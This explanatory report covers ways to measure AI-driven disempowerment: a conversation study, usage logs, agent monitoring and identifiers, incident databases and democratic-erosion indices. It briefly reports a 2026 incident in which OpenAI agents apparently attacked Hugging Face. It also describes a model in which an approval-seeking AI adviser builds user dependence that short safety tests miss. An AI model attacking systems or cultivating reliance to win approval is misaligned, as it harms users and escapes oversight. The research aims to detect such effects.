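Most of these studies use one measure of AI, such as an occupation's exposure or the date when a hospital bought the software. None records which other AI systems act on the measured system's output. The effects of different systems are even harder to separate in national trends, because many kinds of AI spread at the same time.

In the job-application case, let w be the share of applicants with writing assistants and s the share of employers with screening assistants. If the joint effect grows in proportion to both, the percentage of school-leavers who write well is:

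60 − 5w − 2s − 13ws

If both shares rise together from 0 to 1, the figure falls by about 7 points, to 53%, by the time they reach one half. It falls by another 13 points by the time everyone uses both. The interaction speeds up the decline, so an accelerating trend might look like evidence of the interaction.

But the same curve could arise without any interaction. If the loss grew in direct proportion to AI use and eventually reached 20 points, and only a third of that increase in use had happened by the midpoint, the statistics would be almost identical. Better models or late responses from schools could also make a decline accelerate. Any of these could explain why the gap in young workers' employment grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

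Comparing employers in the same town and occupation could help show whether the interaction between applicants' writing assistants and employers' screening systems affects the hiring of beginners. Some firms let AI screen applications, while at others a manager reads every letter. If the interaction matters, the spread of writing assistants should reduce the hiring of beginners more at firms that screen with AI, after allowing for differences in firm size and type of work. Payroll records alone aren't enough for this comparison, because they don't include the applications or identify the system that rejected them.

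## What usage logs, agent records and incident reports show

Companies that run AI assistants have information that payroll data lack, including what people asked for and what the system produced. Their logs can show within days that people have changed how they use AI, long before the change could appear in national statistics. But each company sees only its own part of a longer chain of events.

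### Conversations that could weaken people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that AI assistants were undermining people's control over their own lives. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for "situational disempowerment", which occurs when a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or results in actions that don't fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that she submits even though it doesn't express her view.

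Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on their own values. As an example of a loss that doesn't count, Sharma and colleagues describe someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, much of the decline in unaided writing in the job-application case wouldn't count either.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for distorted beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. The model also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, including whether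 the user was in a vulnerable state. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Rates also vary greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

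The rates of severe cases are sensitive to small errors by the model that rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so many of those ratings could still be wrong. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

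Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

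### Why the trend and the ratings are hard to interpret

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase.

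The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for several months. Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out another explanation, that people started giving feedback for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 500 complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the share of worrying conversations rises from 5% to about 7%, even though their number hasn't changed.

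Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. They gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its value judgements, often because they regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, perhaps because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

This gives some support to the idea that customers' preferences can favour flattering assistants, but developers don't simply train on raw ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

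### From individual conversations to society

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both *Who's in Charge?* and the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. *Who's in Charge?* suggests how the two problems could be connected. Before AI replaces people outright, people working without AI will probably have to compete with people who use it. If the assisted work is cheaper but systematically expresses values its human authors don't hold, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

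This is plausible, but the study measures only the conversations. Sharma and colleagues also note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A person might judge every situation accurately and still have no job, and therefore no bargaining power. A fall in the rates would be good news for users, but it would be weak evidence about whether governments and companies still depend on people.

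### What happens after the user leaves

In the job-application case, an AI company's log would contain the applicant's request and the letter the assistant wrote. It wouldn't show whether she sent the letter, whether a screening assistant rejected it, or how well she could write ten years later. If she used a rival's assistant the next day, that conversation would be in the rival's log. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they couldn't follow even one person's use of Claude across conversations.

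A larger sample of conversations wouldn't fix this, because employers, schools and other AI companies hold the missing information. It also wouldn't include people who never use the product, such as a pupil whose school has stopped teaching composition.

### What the economic usage reports count

AI companies also publish reports on how people use their products. The most regular series is the Anthropic Economic Index. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) introduced five measures: how complex a task is, how much skill it involves, how much autonomy Claude has, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the task is for work, study or personal use. Claude itself produces these measures by answering standard questions about anonymised transcripts.

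The March edition covered one million conversations from a single week in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling, which can reveal hour-to-hour changes. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

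The June report also measures how much of a task people hand over. In ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, a typical session that produced one had a single human prompt. A steady move toward single prompts could be an early sign that people are practising a skill less, although people who write blog posts in a programming tool are not typical writers.

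*How People Use ChatGPT*, a similar study published in 2025 by OpenAI and academic economists, found that more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work. The two companies use different definitions and cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that one company's customers may not represent AI users in general.

To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers work mainly with software-generated labels, totals and summaries of similar conversations, and the reports combine small occupations into larger groups. These protections also prevent outsiders from checking the labels against the original conversations. But Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another AI company could repeat their study on its own users.

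In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying users about their work. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. Of the respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated whole tasks most often were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill. The sample was also unusual, since 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Giving the same people an unaided writing test every year would be more informative.

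None of these reports measures interaction between AI systems. If a company connects Claude to its purchasing software, Anthropic may have a transcript of Claude answering a supplier's message, but the transcript won't necessarily show whether a person or another AI system wrote that message. Anthropic expects AI systems to deal with each other more often, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret.

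### Following one purchase between two agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three ways to make AI agents' dealings easier to trace. An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. Activity logs record what an agent received and did.

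Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent buys oak from a timber merchant's sales agent, and different AI companies run the two agents (the case is invented):

1. The furniture maker tells its agent to spend no more than £15,000.
2. The purchasing agent asks the sales agent for a price.
3. The sales agent checks the merchant's stock and recent demand, and quotes £14,500.
4. The purchasing agent accepts and instructs a bank to pay.

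| Party | What it can record | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the purchasing agent | The £15,000 limit, the messages and the payment instruction | How the sales agent chose its price |
| Company running the sales agent | The stock and demand data, the messages and the quote | The buyer's limit |
| Bank | The payment and both account holders | The negotiation |
| Competition authority | Nothing, unless it has a right to request data | The whole transaction |

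The furniture maker and the merchant will each have an invoice, but how much more they can see depends on what their AI companies show them. If thousands of similar deals slowly pushed up the price of oak, no one could tell from any single one of these records.

With identifiers, an economist could separate deals with agents on both sides from deals with an agent on only one. The German petrol study depended on this comparison, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. An identifier could also carry what Chan and colleagues call an "agent card", with details such as the underlying model. Investigators could then check whether the buyer's and seller's agents were copies of the same system and might share its mistakes.

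Real-time monitoring is less useful for slow effects because a company can flag only what it recognises as a problem at the time, and each oak purchase looks normal on its own. Monitoring could still help if it combined information about many agents, for example to detect suspiciously similar price movements.

Activity logs can help trace slow effects, but only if companies keep them long enough. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may need to outlast the agent, because its effects can appear after it has stopped running or after another agent has taken over its work. Companies have often kept logs only briefly. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google offered some customers a "no-logging" service that kept records for 72 hours.

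Keeping every record for years would be expensive, so companies might store only a sample. If the bank and both AI companies each kept their own random 10% of purchases, all three records would survive for only one purchase in 1,000. If they agreed to keep the same purchases, such as those whose shared reference number ends in 7, all three would survive for one in ten.

### How far companies have adopted these measures

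By late 2026, identifiers for AI agents existed mainly where websites and banks had an immediate use for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so sites can confirm where they came from. In 2025, Visa and Google each published a protocol for payments by AI agents that lets a merchant check that an agent has its user's permission to buy.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser can also look much like a person to the site it visits.

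Many companies log their own agents' activity, but few appear to share those logs with other companies. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. Six months of records could help explain an accident but would cover only a twentieth of the ten-year decline in the job-application case. No public count of transactions between different companies' agents seems to exist, although identifiers would make one possible.

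### How long it takes to reconstruct a sudden event

Even with good logs, reconstructing an incident takes time. OpenAI had a security incident that involved about 1,200 agents over the week of 7 to 13 July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, just over six weeks after that week ended. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published the findings of its own investigation also on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

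This investigation was brief. METR had said a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The event lasted a week, the agents all belonged to one company, the logs existed, and OpenAI gave outsiders access. A slow effect could involve dozens of companies over ten years, with no obvious date from which to start looking. Investigators could use statistics for much of the work instead of reading every transcript, but they would still need compatible records from companies that may have deleted them or be unwilling to cooperate.

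### Why incident databases miss gradual harm

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI across many companies. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported project, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Its entries normally give a date and name the system's developer, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. Someone reporting the decline in writing in the job-application case would struggle to provide any of these details.

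Incident databases are also biased toward events that journalists cover. A submission to the AI Incident Database has to point to a published report, and the OECD draws on news articles for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Journalists are much more likely to write about a system that wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants in one day than about test scores that fall by half a point a year. A rise in the number of entries may only mean that AI is getting more press coverage.

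The databases can include some cumulative harm. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events" and covers harm that one or more AI systems cause "directly or indirectly", so its wording could cover the job-application case. The first entry in the AI Incident Database concerns unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, a problem that built up over many videos but involved a single, identifiable service. Neither database appears to have a routine way to combine many small reports about different systems into evidence of a gradual trend.

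Official reporting rules have a similar gap. Under the AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on when a company establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Nobody has established that link for a slow effect with many contributors.

METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would reveal more of what happens inside companies. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents, drawing on non-public information from four developers. But logging and investigation would still start with an incident that somebody had noticed.

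### Objections to wider logging

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping records of agent activity could threaten privacy. If people use agents for shopping, medical care and writing to friends, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of their users' lives. It would also be easier to search than most existing records, because a few AI companies would hold it. A government could demand access, or a thief could steal it.

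The strength of this objection depends on what the logs are for. To detect a change in how agents trade, a statistical office might need only monthly totals, such as how many timber purchases had agents on both sides and which models they used. These totals reveal little about any individual if the office combines very small groups. Studying whether years of AI use change people's skills or health is more intrusive, because researchers have to follow the same people over time. A panel of volunteers seems more reasonable for this than keeping everyone's conversations, though volunteers may differ from other users.

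Businesses also have reasons to object to sharing logs, which can reveal a firm's suppliers, costs and negotiating limits. Some customers pay for AI services partly because the provider promises not to keep such information. Competitors that share logs can see each other's current prices, which may make it easier to keep prices high. It is safer for companies to send the data to a regulator or statistical office, which publishes totals after a delay.

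Identifiers could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few approved providers, people may have to use those providers even when their logging is excessive or their agents work poorly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers, similar to the free security certificates that the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for certain services or for businesses above a certain size, which would exempt most personal use.

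## Indicators and early warning signals

Finding out whether people are losing influence over what companies make and sell requires indicators of that influence, preferably leading indicators, which tend to move before the outcome people worry about. Logs could one day show how many purchases had AI agents on both sides, but that count wouldn't measure people's influence. In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues list measures that could serve as indicators of influence in the economy, culture and politics.

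### Four proposed measures

Four of these measures would each produce a single number. Complete public data don't seem to exist for any of them, but there are partial substitutes:

| Proposed measure | Closest existing data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National accounts and AI companies' revenue | What AI earns for the firms that use it |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Company surveys about AI agents | Who made each decision |
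| Unsupervised spending by AI | Payment companies' own records | Whether a person approved each purchase |
| Human share of widely consumed content | Estimates of AI use in particular kinds of text | How many people read, watched or heard each item |

Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP to be measured separately from labour and capital, but national accounts have no such category. The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard recommends showing AI separately within investment in software, but this records what organisations spend on AI systems, not the income the systems generate.

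Falling prices would also distort the figure. If a country's accountants pay £100 million a year for AI services, and the price then drops by 90% while their use grows fivefold, their payments fall to £50 million. AI's measured share halves even though it is doing five times as much work.

The measure of corporate decisions depends on what counts as "made by AI". If an AI system recommends closing a factory and the board approves without discussion, the company will record a human decision.

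For content, the size of the audience matters as much as the number of items. Suppose AI makes 900 of the 1,000 videos on a website, and each gets 100 views, while the 100 made by people get 9,100 views each. AI's share is 90% of the videos but only 9% of the viewing. Counts of biomedical papers with signs of AI-assisted writing don't capture this difference, because a paper nobody reads counts the same as one that thousands read.

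Some of their other proposals need less new data. For example, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law, and anyone can measure that complexity because the texts are public.

None of the four numbers measures interaction among AI systems. A purchase counts the same whether the seller is a person or another AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues ask for early warnings of harmful feedback loops and for analysis of AI's role in lobbying, but they don't specify how to measure either.

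### Adoption doesn't prove disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed measures of disempowerment fail to distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if AI wrote everybody's code, programmers might still decide what their software does, and many would welcome the help. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among their open research questions.

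The objection is strongest against the content measure, which could group a novelist who uses AI to write a book she has planned with a company that generates thousands of books automatically. It is weaker against the measure of unsupervised spending, which is already defined by a lack of human control. But that measure would still count someone who lets an agent restock the kitchen within a fixed budget, even though that person has lost very little.

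Adoption figures are more useful for ruling out gradual disempowerment than for showing it. If AI makes hardly any of a country's important decisions, disempowerment can't have gone far there. High adoption could mean either that people have lost control or that they have good tools, so the post suggests adding other kinds of evidence.

Interviews can show what an adoption figure means in a particular job. Researchers might ask loan officers when they last overruled the AI system and what happened afterwards. But people can be wrong about their own influence. Asking people whether they feel disempowered, which the post also suggests, has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted false beliefs from a chatbot still rated those conversations highly.

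Another sign of lost influence is that people can no longer predict what a system will do. The post contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. To test for this loss, researchers could show managers 100 job applications and ask which ones their screening assistant will reject. If the managers' accuracy falls over several years, they understand less about the decisions made on their behalf. Good predictions don't prove control, though, since an applicant may correctly predict that all her letters will fail yet be unable to change the outcome.

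Seeded errors show whether people who approve AI decisions are really checking them. An auditor slips in cases that a careful reviewer should reject and counts how many are approved. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. With 100 seeded cases annually, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% would be clear within a year, much sooner than most social statistics could show a change.

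A reply to the post points out that this test mainly finds the failures its designers expected. The test also misses reviewers who notice a problem but don't act because they fear legal liability, and organisations that respond too slowly. An auditor could detect some of these cases by recording whether anyone corrected the decision and how long that took.

### Formal measures of empowerment

Computer scientists have tried to define influence mathematically. One common measure, used by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, is:

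empowerment = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps | present state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing someone's actions helps to predict what happens. Suppose a woman chooses at random among four doors. If each leads to a different room, her empowerment is 2 bits. If two doors lead to one room and two to another, it is 1 bit. If all four lead to the same room, it is zero, even though she can still choose any door and may like the room.

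Yang and colleagues used this measure to study how an AI assistant affects someone it isn't helping. Their simulated grids contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a neutral assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and how much harm they did depended heavily on the goal the researchers gave them.

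For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms, making it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. A survey of the assistant's users would miss this effect.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever an AI adviser says. In Oberman's model, people rely on advice more as they use it, like a driver who stops checking directions and eventually can't find the route alone. An adviser rewarded for approval may then do best by building up reliance first. In one example, the adviser's best strategy never does this in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a safety test with shorter sessions would not detect this behavior.

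Neither definition is ready for use in official statistics. Yang and colleagues note that empowerment is too hard to compute exactly in complex environments, and their simulated people didn't adapt to the assistant. High empowerment can also be useless, as in the forum post's example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without telling them what the buttons do. Oberman's model compares people with their original unaided ability, which he acknowledges may itself fade with disuse, as in the job-application case.

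Researchers could test whether applicants still influence a benefits office's decisions by sending it matched appeals, some with good grounds and some without, and checking whether the outcomes differ. If the outcomes stopped differing, applicants would have lost influence even if the office still let them appeal.

### How long a steady decline takes to detect

Even with a good indicator of influence, or of the literacy and memory that Critch and Krueger wanted to track, the wait for a clear trend depends on its size, the noise in each reading and the number and spacing of readings. If researchers fit a straight line, its slope has this standard error:

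standard error = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

σ is the typical random error in one reading, tᵢ is the year of each reading, and t̄ is the average of those years. For n annual readings, the sum is n(n² − 1)/12, so each extra year adds more to the sum than the one before. For an 80% chance of detecting a trend at the usual 5% significance level, the yearly change must be at least 2.8 times the standard error.

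Suppose writing skill falls by 0.02 standard deviations a year, and each annual survey has a random error of 0.05 (all the numbers are invented). With nine surveys, the squared deviations of the survey years from their mean sum to 60, so the standard error of the estimated yearly change is 0.0065. The yearly change is then 3.1 times its standard error, which is enough to detect the decline. With eight surveys, it is only 2.6 times.

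| Survey | Random error | Readings needed | Years from first to last | Decline by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.05 | 9 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Every three years | 0.05 | 5 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Every year | 0.025 | 6 | 5 | 0.10 |

Surveying every three years instead of annually delays detection by four years. By then, the decline is almost three times as large as the effect that Facebook's arrival had on students' mental health. Halving the random error brings detection forward by three years, but if the error comes from sampling, this requires surveying four times as many pupils.

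These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that researchers already know how much readings normally vary, that the decline is steady, and that one year's random error doesn't carry over into the next.

They also assume that researchers watch only one indicator. With 20 independent indicators, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing each at the 0.25% level would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the annual survey would then need 11 readings instead of nine, which would take two more years.

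### Signs that a tipping point is near

Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether there are tipping points beyond which people's influence is critically compromised. A straight line fitted to past data can't reveal one in advance. In ecology and climate science, researchers look for critical slowing down, which means that a system near some kinds of tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple model shows why this could be visible in data:

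x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

Here x is how far a quantity is from its normal level, and φ is the fraction of this year's deviation that remains next year. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one year. If φ rises to 0.9, that takes more than six years. The correlation between one reading and the next, called autocorrelation, equals φ, so it rises too. The variance also increases, because old disturbances haven't faded when new ones arrive:

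variance of x = variance of the noise / (1 − φ²)

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases about fourfold, from 1.33 to 5.26 times the variance of the noise.

**The method needs a lot of data.** For an 80% chance of detecting even this large a rise in φ, researchers would need roughly 46 readings before the change and 46 after it. Collecting them would take about 92 years with annual surveys and almost eight years with monthly data. Monthly prices or job advertisements might therefore be suitable, but school tests are too infrequent.

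False alarms are common when a quantity follows a curved trend. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) simulated 12 simple forms of growth and decay, each with two kinds of noise. None of these systems had a tipping point, yet autocorrelation and variance both rose clearly in 11 of the series. Global surface temperatures gave the same signal. Subtracting the underlying trend first removed all of the false alarms.

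A steadily accelerating decline was one of the curves that gave a false alarm with both kinds of noise. Writing skills in the job-application case would follow a similar curve if both kinds of assistant spread at the same steady rate. An analyst who didn't remove the trend could mistake the interaction between the assistants for an approaching collapse. Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether removing the trend might sometimes hide a genuine warning.

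The method can also miss real tipping points. Jäger and Füllsack cite systems that change abruptly without warning, and others in which the structure of a network hides the warning. *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks* examines this problem in networks where a few members have most of the connections. A market in which thousands of agents depend on a handful of AI models might have that structure.

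The theory is less secure than the simple model suggests. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, critical slowing down in physics is a feature of continuous transitions, but the abrupt shifts that worry ecologists resemble a different kind of transition.

Social data are too limited to calculate how often early warning signals of social change are correct. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* looked for these signals in archaeological records from the US Southwest. The records included more than 2,500 dwellings from over 90,000 acres of survey, but they covered only a limited number of periods. A claim that society is approaching an AI tipping point would therefore have almost no track record to support it.

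Researchers might do better by timing recoveries from known shocks. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* describes this approach for energy and transport. If pupils needed one term to regain their writing skills after a school closure in 2027 but three terms after a similar closure in 2035, that would be a warning sign. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes of the slower recovery, such as a shortage of teachers.

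### How researchers measure democratic erosion

Political scientists have long measured one slow loss of influence, the erosion of democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts on elections, courts, the press and other topics. It combines these judgements into indices that run from 0 to 1.

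To separate real decline from noise, V-Dem looks for changes of more than 0.01 in a year on its index of electoral democracy. It counts a country as becoming more autocratic only if these changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*). V-Dem then dates the start of the episode to when the change began. In 2025, 44 countries met this test.

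This rule prevents many false alarms but slows detection. If a country's score fell by 0.02 a year, V-Dem would recognise an episode only after the sixth annual fall. A country whose score fell by 0.009 a year for 20 years would lose 0.18 points without triggering the rule. Nord and colleagues warn that the counts for recent years may rise as more countries pass the threshold.

The world average on V-Dem's broader index of liberal democracy shows a similar delay. It peaked at 0.41 in 2012, but the decline has been statistically significant only since 2020. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for every past year when it updates its data, so the baseline can change. A forecasting question about these scores therefore needs to specify which edition will settle it.

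News reports can provide faster warnings of sudden events. In *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026) compared the meaning of headlines from more than 170 countries with that of example headlines about coups, irregular extensions of leaders' terms and attacks on the judiciary. They combined the results by country and month, and people checked some of the flagged events.

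Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a "nowcast", an estimate of what is happening now, trained on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested on later news up to October 2025. It reports that the nowcast detected events better than methods that search for fixed lists of words, but doesn't give the accuracy as a number.

Forecasting events up to 12 months ahead was harder. In *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*, Vassallo (2026) reports scores of 0.72 to 0.80 on a common measure of how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across different alert thresholds, was only 0.07 to 0.29. Vassallo concludes that human coding will remain important.

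Low precision is almost unavoidable when predicting rare events. Suppose 2% of 170 countries have a coup in a given year, and a model flags 80% of those countries but also 20% of the rest. It would correctly flag about three countries and wrongly flag about 33. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but not if it triggers sanctions.

An unusual reading can also be hard to classify as a warning or a false alarm. Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) built an index of institutional uncertainty from 120 years of newspaper reporting in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*. They say that uncertainty in the United States and Britain is now as high as in the early 1940s, and that other leading measures don't show this. Either their index has detected something early or it is wrong, and the disagreement between measures isn't enough to determine which.

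None of these measures is designed to identify AI's contribution. A pilot index published in 2026 comes closer, scoring 27 countries on how well their democracies could withstand harm from AI. It combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 general ones and groups them under economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarization. The index includes general indicators partly because its designers think the same AI capability is more dangerous under an authoritarian government.

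The index's scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the top ten countries are all liberal democracies. An index of democracy that ignored AI could easily show the same pattern. Three-quarters of the indicators are not specific to AI, so a country's score could also fall because of ordinary politics. The index may help to show where AI could do the most damage, but it doesn't measure whether AI has done any.

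### Weighting, gaming and what counts as decline

The choice of weights can change both the size of a decline and when it started. Nord and colleagues average the same country scores in four ways:

| Weighted by | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (all equal) | 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| Population | 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| Territory | Not reported | Not reported | Same as 1989 |
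| GDP | 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

All of these averages are valid. The population-weighted average describes a typical person's experience, while the GDP-weighted average describes how much of the world's economic power belongs to democracies. A report that gives only one can make the decline look mild or dramatic.

Combining topics into one score raises a similar problem. With a simple average, a country that scores 90 on four topics and 20 on the fifth gets 76, and ranks above a country that scores 70 on all five. With a geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, it gets about 67 and ranks below. In the pilot index, switching to a geometric mean would move New Zealand from 10th to 19th place, because its polarization score is relatively weak. A geometric mean seems more suitable for gradual disempowerment, since wealth may not make up for having no say in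 government. Publishing the separate scores as well would let readers judge each topic separately.

Measures become less reliable once somebody has a reason to improve the score. If regulators limited the share of corporate decisions made by AI, companies could have an employee sign each one, and the official share would fall even if nobody read the decisions. Deliberately planting errors in some decisions would help expose this, provided the company didn't know which cases were tests. Similarly, the pilot index leaves out indicators that aren't available for a country, so a government could raise its score if it stopped publishing an unfavourable one.

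Researchers also disagree about what counts as a decline in democracy. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7 Fall2025* (2025), which describes an event-based dataset, lists polarization, extremist or populist parties and lower voter turnout among the threats to accountability. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy mainly measures elections, freedoms and limits on government power. If turnout fell in a country with fair elections and independent courts, the event dataset could record a threat while V-Dem's score stayed the same.

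Expert judgement is also disputed. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline in democracy, and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers from V-Dem disagreed, partly because a government can weaken courts and the press without changing anything that is easy to count. Ratings of human influence over AI would probably face the same dispute, so it would help to have experts re-rate some old cases each year, without knowing their dates, to check whether their standards have changed.

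Gradual disempowerment could also occur without a decline in any of these indices. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections while AI systems shape most of what the government does, and neither voters nor politicians have much influence over it. To detect this, researchers could compare what voters wanted in opinion surveys with the laws passed over the following years, and check whether the link weakens as government relies more on AI. The comparison would miss cases where AI had already changed what voters wanted.

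## Designing monitoring that can trace causes and prompt action

A falling indicator can show that people are losing a skill or their influence, but tracing the cause requires comparisons set up before the decline began. No government could set up these comparisons for every possible harm, but one could do so for a single outcome it cares about, such as adult literacy.

### A ten-year programme for adult reading and writing

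Here is how the country in the job-application case might go about it (the numbers are invented unless they come from a named source).

In 2027, examiners test 12,000 adults, 100 in each of 120 local areas. Everyone reads unfamiliar texts and writes a page under supervision, without AI. This baseline comes before the changes the programme will study, but too late to record people's skills before chatbots existed.

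The examiners then test the same people every year until 2036. This separates changes in people's skills from changes in who lives in an area, and it takes fewer people than drawing a new sample each year. If the correlation between a person's scores in two different years is 0.8, the measured change has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times that of a single score. With new samples it would be 2 times, so testing the same people gives the same precision with a fifth as many.

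The government controls two AI services, a free writing assistant in job centres and a screening assistant for public-sector vacancies. It randomly assigns each area to receive them in 2028, 2031 or 2034, and each area's job centre to offer the writing assistant to either a quarter or three-quarters of job seekers. Varying this share, as in the French job-search experiment, lets researchers measure effects on people who don't use the assistant. Some of the early areas get only one of the two assistants until 2034, so that researchers can estimate how the two interact.

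Panel members can also agree to share their chat histories, and public employers record which system screened each application. If agents have identifiers, a researcher could trace an application letter from the assistant that drafted it to the one that rejected it, and later link it to the applicant's own test scores.

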